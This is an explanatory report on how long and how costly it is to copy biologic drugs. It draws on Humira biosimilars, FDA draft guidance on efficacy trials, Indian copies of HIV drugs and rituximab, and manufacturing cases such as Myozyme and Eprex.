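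Amgen had finished the science by September 2016 at the latest, so the 6.4-year delay that followed had legal causes. The European launches confirm this. Copies of Humira went on sale in Europe in October 2018, and by May 2019 at least one was available in 24 of the 30 countries that Moorkens and colleagues surveyed. By then Europeans could buy Hyrimoz, Hulio, Idacio and Amjevita (sold there as Amgevita), more than three and a half years before Americans could buy any of them. In Germany the list price of a Humira syringe fell from €955 to €572, and Dutch buyers actually paid between €50 and €99. The average US price in 2019 was $2,536.

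The FDA approved the nine products in the table over almost seven years, but legal settlements delayed their launches, which then all came within ten months of one another. Someone who had only the launch dates would badly overestimate how fast rivals can copy an antibody.

Humira's delay was unusually long. For the first approved biosimilar in each of 16 US markets, Eastern Research Group finds a median of 14 months from application to approval and 26 months from application to launch. Amjevita was approved 10 months after its application and launched after 87.5. The number of patents is a poor guide to the length of the delay. The maker of Enbrel, another arthritis drug, asserted only five patents against Sandoz's copy but won in court, so the copy, which the FDA approved a month before Amjevita, can't go on sale until 2029.

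The city of Baltimore and other buyers of the drug argued that AbbVie had broken antitrust law by amassing patents and by reaching settlements that gave copiers early entry in Europe in exchange for late entry in the United States. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 2022. It reasoned that the settlements involved no payment and let the copiers enter each market before the next patent expired.

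### Why Humira kept its market

Lipitor lost half its prescriptions within weeks of generic atorvastatin's arrival, but Humira lost almost none after nine biosimilars came on sale in 2023. The biosimilars accounted for 0.4% of spending on adalimumab that year. Most had been available for less than six months, but Humira still had 96.3% of prescriptions in the last week of March 2024.

In April 2024 CVS Caremark dropped Humira from its list of covered drugs in favour of Hyrimoz. Caremark is one of the three largest US pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers and negotiate with manufacturers. New Hyrimoz prescriptions rose from 640 a week to 8,300. Humira's share fell to 84.5% in the first week of April and to 71.7% by 10 May, then stayed at about that level into June.

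Even this overstates how much business AbbVie lost. Cordavis, a CVS subsidiary, had agreed with AbbVie to sell an unbranded version of Humira, much as Watson had sold Pfizer's own atorvastatin. In the first week of June, that version accounted for 8.6% of adalimumab prescriptions and branded Humira for 72.3%, so AbbVie's antibody still accounted for about 81%. Hyrimoz had 14.3%, and all the other biosimilars combined had 5.0%.

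The other two large benefit managers followed. Express Scripts announced that it would drop Humira from its largest commercial lists in 2025 and offer four interchangeable biosimilars through a subsidiary. Optum Rx said it would exclude Humira for new patients from January 2025 but let existing patients stay on it.

The interchangeable label seems to have mattered less than the lists. Cyltezo had the label from its first day on the market but sold less than $5 million in 2023, while Amjevita sold $112 million without it, though with a five-month head start. But Optum said it was waiting for interchangeable versions of every strength before it would prefer biosimilars alone, so the label may have influenced the lists.

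Rebates more likely explain why Humira has kept so much of its market. The makers of original biologics commonly pay benefit managers and health plans large secret rebates, so a copier often doesn't know what price it has to beat. A 2020 study of coverage decisions by 17 large commercial health plans found that 33% favoured the original biologic and 14% the biosimilar. Some originals have fared much worse than Humira. Copies of the cancer drugs Avastin and Herceptin have reached 80% or more of the doses sold. These market conditions affect whether anybody will pay to copy the next antibody, though they don't reflect how hard antibodies are to make.

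### What a biosimilar costs

Eastern Research Group modelled a biosimilar project in stages, as its researchers had done for generics. The model's figures come from the interviews, published studies, and the records of 151 clinical studies covering 43 biosimilars. To account for failures, the model divides the cost of a stage by the chance that a project entering that stage will reach the market. It then adds the cost of tying up the money, at 8.2% a year after inflation.

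Dividing by the chance of success greatly raises the cost of the early work. Of 100 projects to copy a highly complex biologic, 50 get through the laboratory stage, 40 through the blood-level studies and about 35 through the efficacy trials. With nearly two failures for every success, the $14.2 million spent on laboratory work per project becomes about $41 million per success, even before counting the few products that fail at the FDA.

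These are the averages for a biosimilar of a drug that sells more than $1 billion a year:

| Stage | Cost | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work and process development | $13.5 million | 39.5 |
| Blood-level studies | $37.1 million | 16.6 |
| Efficacy trials | $56.8 million | 31.7 |
| Application and approval | $1.0 million | 24 |
| Patent litigation | $16.0 million | 23.6 |
| Preparing the launch | $11.0 million | 23.6 |
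| Whole project | $135.4 million | |
| Including failed projects | $199.2 million | |
| Including failures and the cost of capital | $331.6 million | |

The stages overlap, so the total is shorter than the sum of their lengths. The two kinds of human study together take 40.5 months. If the litigation and launch preparation run alongside the rest, the project takes about 104 months, or a little under nine years.

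More than a decade earlier, two economists, whom Healthcare Dive cites without naming, had estimated that a biosimilar would take seven to eight years and $100 million to $250 million to develop, and that an ordinary generic would cost $1 million to $4 million. The newer estimates, both from the same research group, fall within those ranges, at $135.4 million in cash for a biosimilar and $2.4 million for a generic tablet. With failures and capital included, an approved biosimilar costs about 60 times as much to develop as an approved generic tablet.

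Patent litigation accounts for only 12% of the cash cost of a biosimilar project, so the patents hurt Humira's copiers far more through delay than through legal fees. Human studies account for 69%, and AI developers don't have to run them. The laboratory work is the part most like rebuilding a closed model, and it takes only a tenth of the money but more than three years.

### Why smaller drugs attract few copiers

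To see whether a copier would recover its costs, Eastern Research Group estimated ten years of sales from the history of six US markets with at least two established biosimilars. Early entrants have earned much more than later ones, and prices have fallen as competitors arrived. The table gives the expected value of an approved biosimilar in millions of dollars, after subtracting development costs and adjusting for the delay before revenue comes in. The columns group the original drugs by their annual sales before any biosimilar entered the market.

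| Order of entry | Over $1 billion | $500 million to $1 billion | Under $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,492 | 1,468 | −34 |
| Second | 6,089 | 840 | −131 |
| Third | 3,045 | 279 | −218 |
| Fourth or fifth | 1,325 | −39 | −267 |

In the middle column, the first company expects sales worth $1.81 billion in today's money and spends $344 million on development, failures and capital, for a profit of almost $1.5 billion. The fourth company would spend the same amount but expects only $306 million in sales, so it would lose $39 million by entering. In the smallest markets, even the first company loses money. Several people in the industry told the researchers that they wouldn't consider copying a drug with sales below $500 million.

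If copying one of these drugs cost only $5.3 million, like an approved generic tablet, even the fourth company in a small market, with expected sales of $47 million, would have plenty left to cover manufacturing. So demand alone would support four or five copies, but the fixed cost of development deters companies from making that many. That also limits how far prices fall, since the steepest discounts on generics appear only with four or more producers.

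The estimates are rough. The first company's $9.5 billion in a large market has a confidence interval from $2.5 billion to $40 billion, and the fourth company's small loss in a mid-sized market could easily be a gain. The model also leaves out the cost of making the drug, which would lower every figure. The researchers excluded adalimumab because its biosimilars were too new, but in their model even the fourth or fifth copy of a drug that large is worth $1.3 billion. Idacio and Yuflyma each sold about half a million dollars' worth or less in 2023. Those were only their first few months, but the low sales suggest the model overestimates what copies are worth in markets where the original company pays large rebates to keep its sales.

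The FDA says only about 10% of the biologics expected to lose patent protection over the next decade have a biosimilar in development.

### The FDA's plan to drop most efficacy trials

On 29 October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance under which most biosimilar makers would no longer need to run an efficacy trial. The agency was responding to the results of past trials as much as to their cost. Schiestl and colleagues had reviewed the trials behind the biosimilars approved in the United States and Europe up to late 2019, and in 36 of 38 instances the trial confirmed that the products were similar. Webster and colleagues reviewed applications in four jurisdictions from 2006 to 2019 and found no biosimilar that had matched its original in laboratory and blood-level studies and then failed to win approval because of an efficacy trial.

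Trials in patients are poor at detecting small differences between a biologic and its copy, because doctors often prescribe biologics at doses where a little more or less makes no difference to the patient. Patients would probably respond just as well to a slightly weaker copy, but a laboratory test of how strongly the antibody binds to its target could still detect the difference. Koblitz (2025), in *The Tests They Are A-Changing*, quotes the FDA's view that laboratory comparison is now "generally more sensitive" than a clinical one.

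The draft tells companies to consider skipping the trial when three conditions hold:

- Both products come from clonal cell lines (cells that all descend from a single cell), are highly purified, and lend themselves to thorough laboratory analysis.
- Scientists generally understand how the original's quality attributes affect its efficacy, and the laboratory tests can measure those attributes.
- A blood-level study in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

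The FDA would still want that blood-level study and a check for immune reactions. Some products could still need an efficacy trial, and RAPS gives the example of drugs that act locally. Koblitz notes that the agency will keep deciding case by case and that it gives companies little help in predicting its decisions.

How much companies would save by skipping the efficacy trial is less clear than the headlines suggested. The FDA says that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. At the announcement it also estimated that companies could save $100 million per product, as Healthcare Dive reported, and by March 2026 its estimate was up to $150 million and two to four years, according to FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs*. Because $150 million is more than the entire cash cost of an average biosimilar in the health department's study, that saving is possible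 only for unusually expensive projects. Eastern Research Group estimates a saving of $24 million, or 17.8%, although it puts the cost of the efficacy stage at $56.8 million. Part of the gap may arise because it expects companies to need more thorough laboratory and blood-level work in place of the trial.

In the same study, dropping the trial raises the expected value of a biosimilar in a large market by $84 million. If the gain were similar in smaller markets, the fourth company in a mid-sized market would go from a loss of $39 million to a profit of about $45 million. In a small market, the first company would also make a profit, but the second would still lose money. Dropping the trial would therefore add a biosimilar maker in some markets, but it wouldn't attract as many producers as popular pills do.

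On 9 March 2026 the FDA also proposed cutting some blood-level studies. A company that has tested its copy against a version of the original bought abroad may no longer need a third group of volunteers to link the foreign version to the American one. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) explains that the FDA dropped its advice that at least one blood-level study should compare the copy directly with the US product, as long as the company can justify the alternative scientifically. *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports the agency's estimates that such studies cost $40 million on average, about 30% of the total, and that companies could save up to half of that. The health department's study put the saving from accepting a foreign original at only $5.1 million. Companies would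 still have to compare the copy with the original in humans. Skadden's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development* (2026) describes the proposals as bringing the US rules closer to Europe's.

Both documents appear to still be drafts in late 2026. The FDA's commissioner had expected to finish the first within three to six months, and the comment period on the second closed on 11 May. Meanwhile, the agency has withdrawn its main scientific guidance on biosimilars, issued in 2015, because it no longer reflected the agency's thinking. Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, reports that biosimilar makers support the October draft but want the FDA to make laboratory comparison the explicit default, while PhRMA, the trade group for the companies behind the originals, has taken a different view. In August, the head of the FDA's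 biosimilars office told a conference that the agency was moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where the science calls for them, according to 안 (2026), in *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다···"시장 진입 확대*.

The interchangeable label may disappear too. The FDA now generally advises against switching studies, and Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance for looser biosimilar testing requirements* describes a plan to extend the label to every approved biosimilar. But the 2010 Act includes the distinction, and RAPS's *Manufacturers seek more alignment, consistency in FDA biosimilar, interchangable strategy document* reports that manufacturers' groups have asked Congress to align the US definition with those of other regulators.

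## HIV drugs and rituximab in India, where patents did not block copies

From 1972 until the end of 2004, Indian law allowed patents on methods of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Copiers could therefore sell their products with little legal delay of the kind that held back Amgen's copy of Humira. This makes the period useful to forecasters who want to know how long copying itself takes.

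### A patent law for processes only

Before 1972, India had a colonial patent law, and foreign companies dominated its drug market. Around 1960 a US Senate committee placed India among the countries with the highest drug prices. The Indian parliament replaced the law with the Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in April 1972. Under the new act, inventors of medicines could patent "only methods or processes of manufacture" (quoted in Keayla 1997, *TRIPS Agreement on Patent Laws*).

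Even the process patents were weak. They lasted at most seven years, and three years after the grant any Indian company could automatically get a licence for a royalty of no more than 4%. In a lawsuit, the patent holder had to prove that a rival had used its process, which is hard to do from outside the rival's factory. A rival could also legally avoid a patent on a small molecule's synthesis by finding another way to make the same molecule.

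Indian companies had less than a quarter of the domestic market in 1970, and by 1991 they made 80% of the finished medicines produced in the country. Tariffs, import limits and price controls also helped them, so the effect of the patent law is easier to see in a comparison with Pakistan, which was only slightly richer but granted product patents. *The Introduction of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in India* (Lanjouw, 1997) reports that four leading drugs cost 3 to 14 times as much in Pakistan as in India.

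India joined the World Trade Organization in 1995 and had ten years to bring back product patents. It did so in 2005 (Mueller, *The Tiger Awakens*).

### Gaps between the first launch and India

Lanjouw spent six months in India from September 1996, interviewing drug companies and officials, and listed 24 drugs that were among the country's 500 best-selling brands in 1993 and still under patent in Europe. For 11 of them, the list gives the exact years when the drug was first launched anywhere and when it arrived in India.

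| Drug | Use | First launch | India | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cefuroxime axetil | Bacterial infections | 1988 | 1990 | 2 |
| Ciprofloxacin | Bacterial infections | 1986 | 1989 | 3 |
| Norfloxacin | Bacterial infections | 1984 | 1988 | 4 |
| Ranitidine | Stomach ulcers | 1981 | 1985 | 4 |
| Famotidine | Stomach ulcers | 1984 | 1989 | 5 |
| Captopril | High blood pressure | 1980 | 1985 | 5 |
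| Enalapril | High blood pressure | 1984 | 1989 | 5 |
| Astemizole | Allergies | 1983 | 1988 | 5 |
| Ceftazidime | Bacterial infections | 1983 | 1988 | 5 |
| Aciclovir | Herpes | 1981 | 1988 | 7 |
| Cefaclor | Bacterial infections | 1979 | 1991 | 12 |

The median is five years, but the chemistry probably took much less. India's drugs controller estimated that the first applicant for a drug needed about three years for trials and approval. Company executives told Lanjouw that they usually waited to see how well a drug did abroad before they spent much on a process for making it. That leaves perhaps a year or two for the chemistry, although some of that work must have overlapped with the trials.

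Most of the Indian dates are approvals, and some may have gone to the inventor's own subsidiary. But copiers often arrived first. Glaxo tried to be first into India with ranitidine, which it sold as Zantac, but faced seven Indian competitors at launch. Bayer held ciprofloxacin back because it thought the Indian price was too low, so Ranbaxy introduced it. Seven years later, 48 companies were selling it.

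Cefaclor took 12 years although its structure was as public as the others'. Its maker, the American company Eli Lilly, expected the long, complex synthesis to keep copiers away even after the patent on the molecule expired. Ranbaxy spent three years and $20 million developing its own process, which it had by 1991. One of its executives told Lanjouw that Lilly had patented 56 processes and that Ranbaxy had found the 57th. Some of the effort went into avoiding Lilly's patents, which mattered for exports, so the chemistry alone may have taken less than three years.

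Keayla lists eight drugs that Indian companies introduced four to six years after the first launch abroad. Keayla campaigned against product patents, so had a reason to show that Indian companies copied quickly. The list is also not independent of Lanjouw's, because the two share three drugs and Lanjouw took some dates from Keayla's earlier work.

Both lists leave out drugs that never reached India. Bhaduri and Brenner (2011), in *Determinants of drug launch delay in pre-TRIPS India*, started with 633 drugs launched in Germany between 1990 and 2004. Only 201 of them reached India in those years, including 47 that launched there before Germany. Konwar et al. (2021), in *An evaluation of drug lag in India*, call such a shortfall an absolute drug lag and a delay a relative lag.

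The 432 missing drugs were not necessarily hard to copy. Lanjouw heard that Indian regulators often rejected drugs they considered unnecessary, and companies picked drugs that would sell. According to Bhaduri and Brenner, 85% of blockbusters (drugs with global sales of at least $1 billion a year) reached India, compared with 40% of the drugs that the FDA had singled out as major advances. In any given month, a blockbuster that had not yet reached India was five to eight times as likely to arrive as a non-blockbuster.

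Drugs that came out in Germany from 1995 on also reached India faster, by a factor of 2.4 or 6.3 depending on the statistical model. Bhaduri and Brenner suspect that Indian companies were hurrying to launch before product patents returned, but they had no data on which companies launched the drugs. The companies had probably also become better at copying.

### Cipla's three HIV drugs

The best-known Indian copies are HIV medicines. In February 2001 the generics company Cipla offered the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) a year's supply of stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, each taken twice daily, for $350 a patient. MSF had to give the drugs to patients free, and governments would have to pay $600 (MSF, *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day*, 2001). The same three drugs cost about $10,400 a year in the United States, according to MSF figures reported in The Scientist.

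The offer was for three separate tablets. Cipla then set out to combine the three drugs in a single pill, Triomune. HIV Treatment Bulletin's *Cipla announces plan to manufacture 3-in-1 HIV pil* quotes its chairman, Yusuf Hamied, as saying that the company was applying for permission to launch it in India. Stavudine and lamivudine could in theory work against each other if mixed, so Cipla made a two-layer tablet that kept stavudine apart from the other two drugs, according to aidsmap. Its researchers then gave the pill to healthy volunteers and compared the drug levels in their blood with those from taking the three drugs separately.

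Different companies marketed the three drugs in Europe and North America, so nobody there could sell a pill combining all three without an agreement among rivals. Cipla did not need an agreement because Indian law protected none of the molecules.

Prices had begun to fall a few months before the offer. Act Up-Paris (2002), an AIDS activist group, reports that the first Indian version of the combination appeared in October 2000 at $800 a year. By August 2001 Ranbaxy was asking $287, according to MSF's *Accessing ARVs*, and the brand companies had cut their lowest price for the same three drugs from $10,439 to $712 in about a year. Such a large, fast cut suggests that the old price depended far more on the lack of competition than on the cost of making the pills.

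The price kept falling as more companies entered the market. MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003) lists a price of $201 from Hetero, another Indian producer, and $727 from the brands. Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India* (2003) reported that Cipla cut the price of Triomune that December from about $280 to $140. The new price was 1.3% of what the brands had charged in mid-2000.

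These prices show several companies making the same three drugs and competing almost entirely on price, as generic makers do in the United States once exclusivity ends. They don't show when an Indian company first copied each drug, so they can't be used to extend Lanjouw's table.

### Dr. Reddy's copy of rituximab

Rituximab is an antibody that treats lymphoma and rheumatoid arthritis by attaching to a protein on B cells, a type of white blood cell. The FDA approved it in 1997, and Roche was selling it in India as MabThera by about 2001. Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, a generics company in Hyderabad, launched its own version, Reditux, in April 2007. India had product patents again by then, but only for inventions with applications from 1995 or later, and rituximab was already in human trials in 1993.

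Dr. Reddy's began the project in 2003, so the work took about four years. The company spent more than $10 million, according to BioSpectrum India's *Reditux, an affordable biosimilar monoclonal antibody* (2008), and built a new area for production at a 200-litre scale. It already sold a copy of Neupogen, a simpler biologic. The head of its biologics division told the magazine that the only real challenge had been assembling people with the right skills.

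A 500 mg vial of Reditux cost 39,996 rupees, about 40% of what MabThera had cost, and Roche then cut its list price by about a fifth. Within a year Reditux had around a third of the market, and two and a half times as many patients were taking rituximab as before. Dr. Reddy's estimated that these were still fewer than 5% of the patients who needed it.

Dr. Reddy's won approval with a single-arm study in patients with an aggressive lymphoma, according to The Center for Biosimilars. Every patient in such a study receives the copy, so it can show that people respond to the drug but not whether they would have done better on the original. India had no separate rules for biosimilars until 2012, by which time regulators had approved about 20, at first under the guidelines for original biologics, according to *Biosimilars in Oncology*.

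Later reviewers objected mainly that nobody had compared Reditux head to head with the original. *What do oncologists need to know about biosimilar products?* states that it is "not a true biosimilar" for this reason. *Potential impact of subsequent entry biologics in nephrology practice in Canada* adds that Europe and North America could not license it under their rules. Such products are called "intended copies", which *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics* defines as copies that have not met the international requirements for showing similarity.

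The studies that followed were mostly reassuring, but weak. GaBI Online's *Rituximab 'similar biologic' shows equivalent efficacy and safety* (2014) reports one in which doctors at the Tata Memorial Centre in Mumbai reviewed the records of lymphoma patients who had received chemotherapy with either product. Of 101 patients on MabThera, 75% had a complete remission, compared with 82% of 72 patients on Reditux. Five-year survival was 66% with MabThera and 76% with Reditux. With groups this small, the true difference in remission could have been anywhere from about 5 points in MabThera's favour to 19 in Reditux's. The doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

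Laboratory tests found Reditux and MabThera, the original drug, close but perhaps not identical. In *Aptamers as quality control tool for production, storage and biosimilarity*, researchers tested both with six aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Five gave the same signal for both drugs, and one distinguished between them. A study of how 21 patients' bodies handled Reditux reported blood levels similar to those for the original, but a much lower estimate of the volume through which the drug first spreads. *Past, Present, and Future of Rituximab* mentions differences in the patients' tumours and in method as possible explanations.

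Dr. Reddy's later ran the comparisons it had skipped. *Randomized, Double-Blind, Pharmacokinetic Equivalence Trial Comparing DRL-Rituximab With MabThera* (Viswabandya, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared blood levels of the two drugs in lymphoma patients. For its applications in rich countries, Dr. Reddy's also lists a blood-level study against both the European and the American originals, an efficacy trial, and a study of safety and immune reactions. By then the company was selling its rituximab in India and more than 25 emerging markets, according to Medical Dialogues.

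The FDA's *BLA Approval* letter of 31 July 2026 licenses the product as Zimrixby, a biosimilar of Rituxan, which Dr. Reddy's will make in Hyderabad. The agency had received the application in April 2023 and sent it back in October 2025. The approval does not show whether the version of Reditux launched in 2007 would have qualified, because Dr. Reddy's may have changed the process since. It came 19 years after the Indian launch. Patents explain only part of the wait, because the main US patent was due to expire in 2016, more than six years before Dr. Reddy's applied.

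### Development time without the legal wait

Without product patents, a successful small-molecule drug typically reached India about five years after its first launch anywhere, and developing the copy took one to three of those years. That fits the roughly 30 months that Eastern Research Group allows for developing a generic tablet before the FDA's review. The copy of rituximab took nine and a half years, including four years of development. The antibody therefore took about twice as long to launch, but the difference in development time may be smaller. Ranbaxy spent three years and $20 million on cefaclor. That was more money than Dr. Reddy's said it had spent on Reditux, its copy of rituximab, although part of Ranbaxy's money went into getting round patents.

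The four years understate what a biosimilar takes, because the Indian regulator required so little evidence. Dr. Reddy's spent about as long on the whole project, and perhaps as much money, as Eastern Research Group estimates for the laboratory stage alone when copying a best-selling drug, and Indian wages were lower. Most of what Dr. Reddy's saved in 2007 was the cost of proving similarity, which it had to pay later to sell in the United States.

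Market size and skills also affected the timing. A cheap ulcer pill had many buyers in India, while very few lymphoma patients could afford rituximab even at Dr. Reddy's price, so the company had less reason to hurry. Indian chemists had been copying small molecules since the 1970s, but few people in India knew how to make antibodies in 2003. These two factors may account for much of the six years between rituximab's US approval and the start of the project. If so, a second Indian antibody should have taken less time, but one case can't confirm that. The lists of small molecules are also short, and they leave out failed projects.

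## Myozyme and enoxaparin, two tests of "the process is the product"

The FDA licensed Dr. Reddy's rituximab as a biosimilar in 2026, although the company had neither Roche's cells nor its process. Taken literally, "the process is the product" means that outsiders can never properly copy a biologic, and anyone who took it that way would have expected the company to fail. Most people in the field now treat the saying as a warning that a copied biologic needs more checking than a copied pill. On that reading, outsiders can copy a biologic once their tests are good enough, so a forecaster's estimates will differ greatly depending on which reading they use.

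### From a rule for factories to an argument against copies

Makers of early biologics treated the saying as practical advice. A company that could not fully analyse its protein kept its commercial process the same as the one that had made its clinical trial batches, because the trial results should then still apply. According to a history of protein drugs in the trade journal BioPharm International, US licensing already reflected the idea, since a company needed one licence for the product and another for the factory.

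By the early 2000s opponents of copying had turned the advice into an argument, which a question-and-answer article in BioPharm International set out in about 2003. Approval of a generic depends on showing that it is the same as the original. The article argued that no copier could show this for a biologic, because biologics vary from batch to batch and vary more between manufacturers, so "generic biologics" from different manufacturers "cannot exist". According to the article, every copy would need its own clinical trials, and the safety studies might have to enrol more patients than the original's had.

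They supported this by quoting Mark McClellan, then the head of the FDA, who said in 2002 that some biologics "do not currently lend themselves to being copied generically". The word "currently" left room for change, and the headline of the news story they cited said that the FDA's policy might change under McClellan. Other specialists were less sure that copying was impossible. Theresa Gerrard, who had run a division of the FDA's biologics centre, wrote in the first volume of BioProcess International that some people thought generic biotech products unworkable because nobody could fully characterize them, while others thought the first ones were close.

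Companies used the argument to protect their original drugs. In February 2003 Aventis, which sold the blood thinner Lovenox, petitioned the FDA to refuse any copy until chemists had fully characterized the drug, unless the copier used an equivalent process or ran clinical trials. The FDA took more than seven years to answer.

The argument depends on two claims. The first, which hardly anybody disputes, is that the process shapes the product. The second is that laboratories cannot measure the product well enough to tell whether a difference matters. That claim was about the instruments of 2003, and better instruments could make it false.

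### How a process leaves its mark on a protein

A copier can match the order of a protein's amino acids exactly, but its folding and the sugars attached to it are harder to control. A cell first attaches a block of sugars rich in mannose. As the protein moves through the cell, enzymes trim the mannose away and add other sugars, such as galactose and fucose. The enzymes don't fully process every molecule, so each batch is a mixture. *On the achievable consistency of glycan distribution in biomanufacturing of therapeutic mAbs* (Zhu, Shipman and colleagues, 2026) identified 39 different sugar structures on the cancer antibody trastuzumab and 38 on adalimumab. The proportions depend on the type of cell, the ingredients of the growth medium, the growing conditions and the purification.

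Small shifts in these proportions can change what an antibody does. Trastuzumab, which Roche sells as Herceptin, attaches to a protein called HER2 on breast cancer cells. Part of its effect comes from immune cells that bind to the antibody's tail and kill the cancer cell. They bind more tightly when the sugars on the tail lack fucose or contain extra mannose. Two batches with the same amino acids can therefore kill cancer cells at different rates in the laboratory.

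Tissue plasminogen activator (tPA), a protein that dissolves blood clots, is the standard example of a manufacturing change that affected patients. When its makers moved production from rolling bottles to stirred tanks, the sugars attached to the protein changed, and so did the proportion of molecules that had been cut internally. In people, a given dose of the new version produced different blood levels and a different response.

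The Biogen case is more ambiguous. Biogen wanted to make the same interferon, a multiple sclerosis drug, that its German partner Bioferon had used in clinical trials. Bioferon shared its manufacturing information and samples from the middle of the process, but Biogen's first attempt still didn't match. Its second did, and the FDA let Biogen rely on the trials of Bioferon's product for its own drug, Avonex. Having the manufacturing information did not guarantee a match, but laboratory tests could distinguish the failed version from the successful one.

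Impurities also cause difficulty, because each manufacturing process leaves its own. According to the same question-and-answer article, a typical chemical drug goes through 40 to 50 critical tests during manufacture, and a typical biologic 250 or more.

### Myozyme in larger tanks

Myozyme treats Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. Glycogen builds up and damages the muscles, and in babies it often enlarges the heart. Patients receive the enzyme they lack, alglucosidase alfa, as an infusion every two weeks. Genzyme first grew the cells that make the enzyme in 160-litre vessels, then moved to 2,000 litres and later to 4,000 to supply more patients. In a letter to patients, Genzyme (2009) called this kind of scale-up standard practice.

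In 2006 European regulators approved the 2,000-litre product for all patients with the disease. The FDA approved the 160-litre product the same year, but supply was so limited that Genzyme reserved it for infants and children, according to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease*. When Genzyme then tried to bring the 2,000-litre version to the United States, the FDA said the two were different products because their sugars differed, as Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another* reported. Genzyme had to file a new licence application for the larger-scale version, and in the meantime supplied it to some American patients through a temporary access programme.

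In 2010 the FDA licensed the larger-scale enzyme under a new name, Lumizyme, but only for patients aged eight or older whose disease had begun after infancy and had not enlarged the heart. European regulators, by contrast, accepted the 4,000-litre enzyme for patients of every age because physical and chemical tests had shown it to be comparable to the version they had already approved, according to EMA's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015).

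Genzyme set out to prove to the FDA that the 4,000-litre enzyme was as good for babies as the 160-litre enzyme. It planned to treat 24 infants for a year, giving the 160-litre enzyme to those in the United States and the 4,000-litre enzyme to those elsewhere, and to compare changes in the size of their hearts. The first infant joined in August 2012. Two years later Genzyme had enrolled four, only one of whom was receiving the 4,000-litre enzyme.

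On 1 August 2014 the FDA extended Lumizyme's licence to all Pompe patients. It had concluded from other biochemical and clinical data that the products made at the two scales were comparable, according to a company announcement in Pharmaceutical Processing World. Genzyme then stopped the trial. The EMA's reviewers noted that four patients were too few to support any conclusion about comparability.

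Myozyme supports the saying, because the enzyme's sugars shifted enough for the FDA to notice when Genzyme changed the scale of its own process. The case is much weaker evidence that the shift mattered to patients, since the FDA eventually accepted the 4,000-litre enzyme for everyone. A real difference is still possible, because the version the FDA had turned away came from 2,000-litre tanks. The delay lasted more than five and a half years, much of it probably because babies with untreated Pompe disease are so rare that Genzyme could not fill even a small trial. A rival trying to copy the enzyme would have had the same problem, without any of Genzyme's records.

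### Eprex and its syringes

Eprex is the most serious known case of a process change that harmed patients. It is a version of erythropoietin, a kidney hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson has sold it outside the United States since 1988, mainly for people with kidney disease. In 1998 the company replaced human albumin, a blood protein that had kept the drug stable, with polysorbate 80, a synthetic stabilizer.

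Over the next few years, more patients on Eprex developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies against the drug that also blocked the erythropoietin their bodies still produced. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, and they needed transfusions to survive.

The condition remained rare even then, as the rates per 10,000 patient-years in *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* show. (One patient-year is one person treated for one year.) These are the estimates for kidney patients between 1998 and 2003:

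| Product | Main market | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Eprex | Outside the US | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| NeoRecormon | Europe | 0.14 to 0.2 |
| Epogen and Procrit | US | 0.06 to 0.2 |

The highest rate for Eprex is equivalent to one case for every 2,200 people treated for a year, compared with one in 50,000 for the other products. More than 90% of the patients who fell ill had taken Eprex, and nearly all of them had received it under the skin rather than into a vein.

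The leading explanation concerns the rubber stoppers in the prefilled syringes. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* describes a technical investigation which found that organic compounds had leached into the drug from uncoated stoppers when the syringe contained polysorbate 80. Researchers suspect that these compounds acted as adjuvants, substances that provoke a stronger immune response, as some vaccine ingredients do. The uncoated stoppers had been in use since 1994, four years before the increase, so on this account the illness would have required both the stoppers and the polysorbate.

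The formulation without albumin may instead have been less stable when it got warm, a possibility that *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* lists alongside the leaching theory. Singapore's regulator, HSA, also lists breaks in refrigeration among the proposed causes.

From 2002, authorities in the affected countries told doctors not to give Eprex under the skin, and in 2004 the company began replacing the stoppers with coated ones. Cases fell to about their old level. The fall fits the stopper theory, but because the injection route also changed, the timing doesn't show whether the new stoppers caused it. The HSA has since reported a new increase in Singapore, which the old stoppers probably can't explain.

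Sandoz had a similar problem with HX575, its biosimilar of Eprex. It stopped a trial after two patients developed antibodies that neutralized the drug. The likely cause, according to *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa*, was tungsten from the heat-resistant pins that the syringe makers used to shape the glass. The tungsten had made the protein clump in a few syringes.

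In both cases the trouble seems to have come from the liquid or the container, not the cells. A laboratory that compared only the purified protein before and after the change might have found nothing wrong. Johnson & Johnson knew its own process completely, but the problem still occurred. So the Eprex case supports the idea that small manufacturing changes can have large effects, but it gives little reason to think that an outsider is in a worse position than the original maker.

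### Routine changes under ICH Q5E

If every process change made a new product, original biologics would have become new products many times over. Manufacturers change their processes when suppliers stop making equipment, demand grows, or production moves to another site. A survey of 29 biologics on sale in the European Union counted more than 400 reported manufacturing changes, about 14 per product. Regulators classed about 5% of them as carrying a high risk to quality or safety.

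Companies handle these changes under ICH Q5E, a guideline from an international body that works to align drug regulations. A company compares batches from before and after a change, and must show that their quality attributes are highly similar and that the change hasn't harmed safety or efficacy. According to BioProcess International, it needs animal studies or clinical trials only if the laboratory results leave doubt. The industry calls this showing comparability, and it doesn't require the two versions to be identical.

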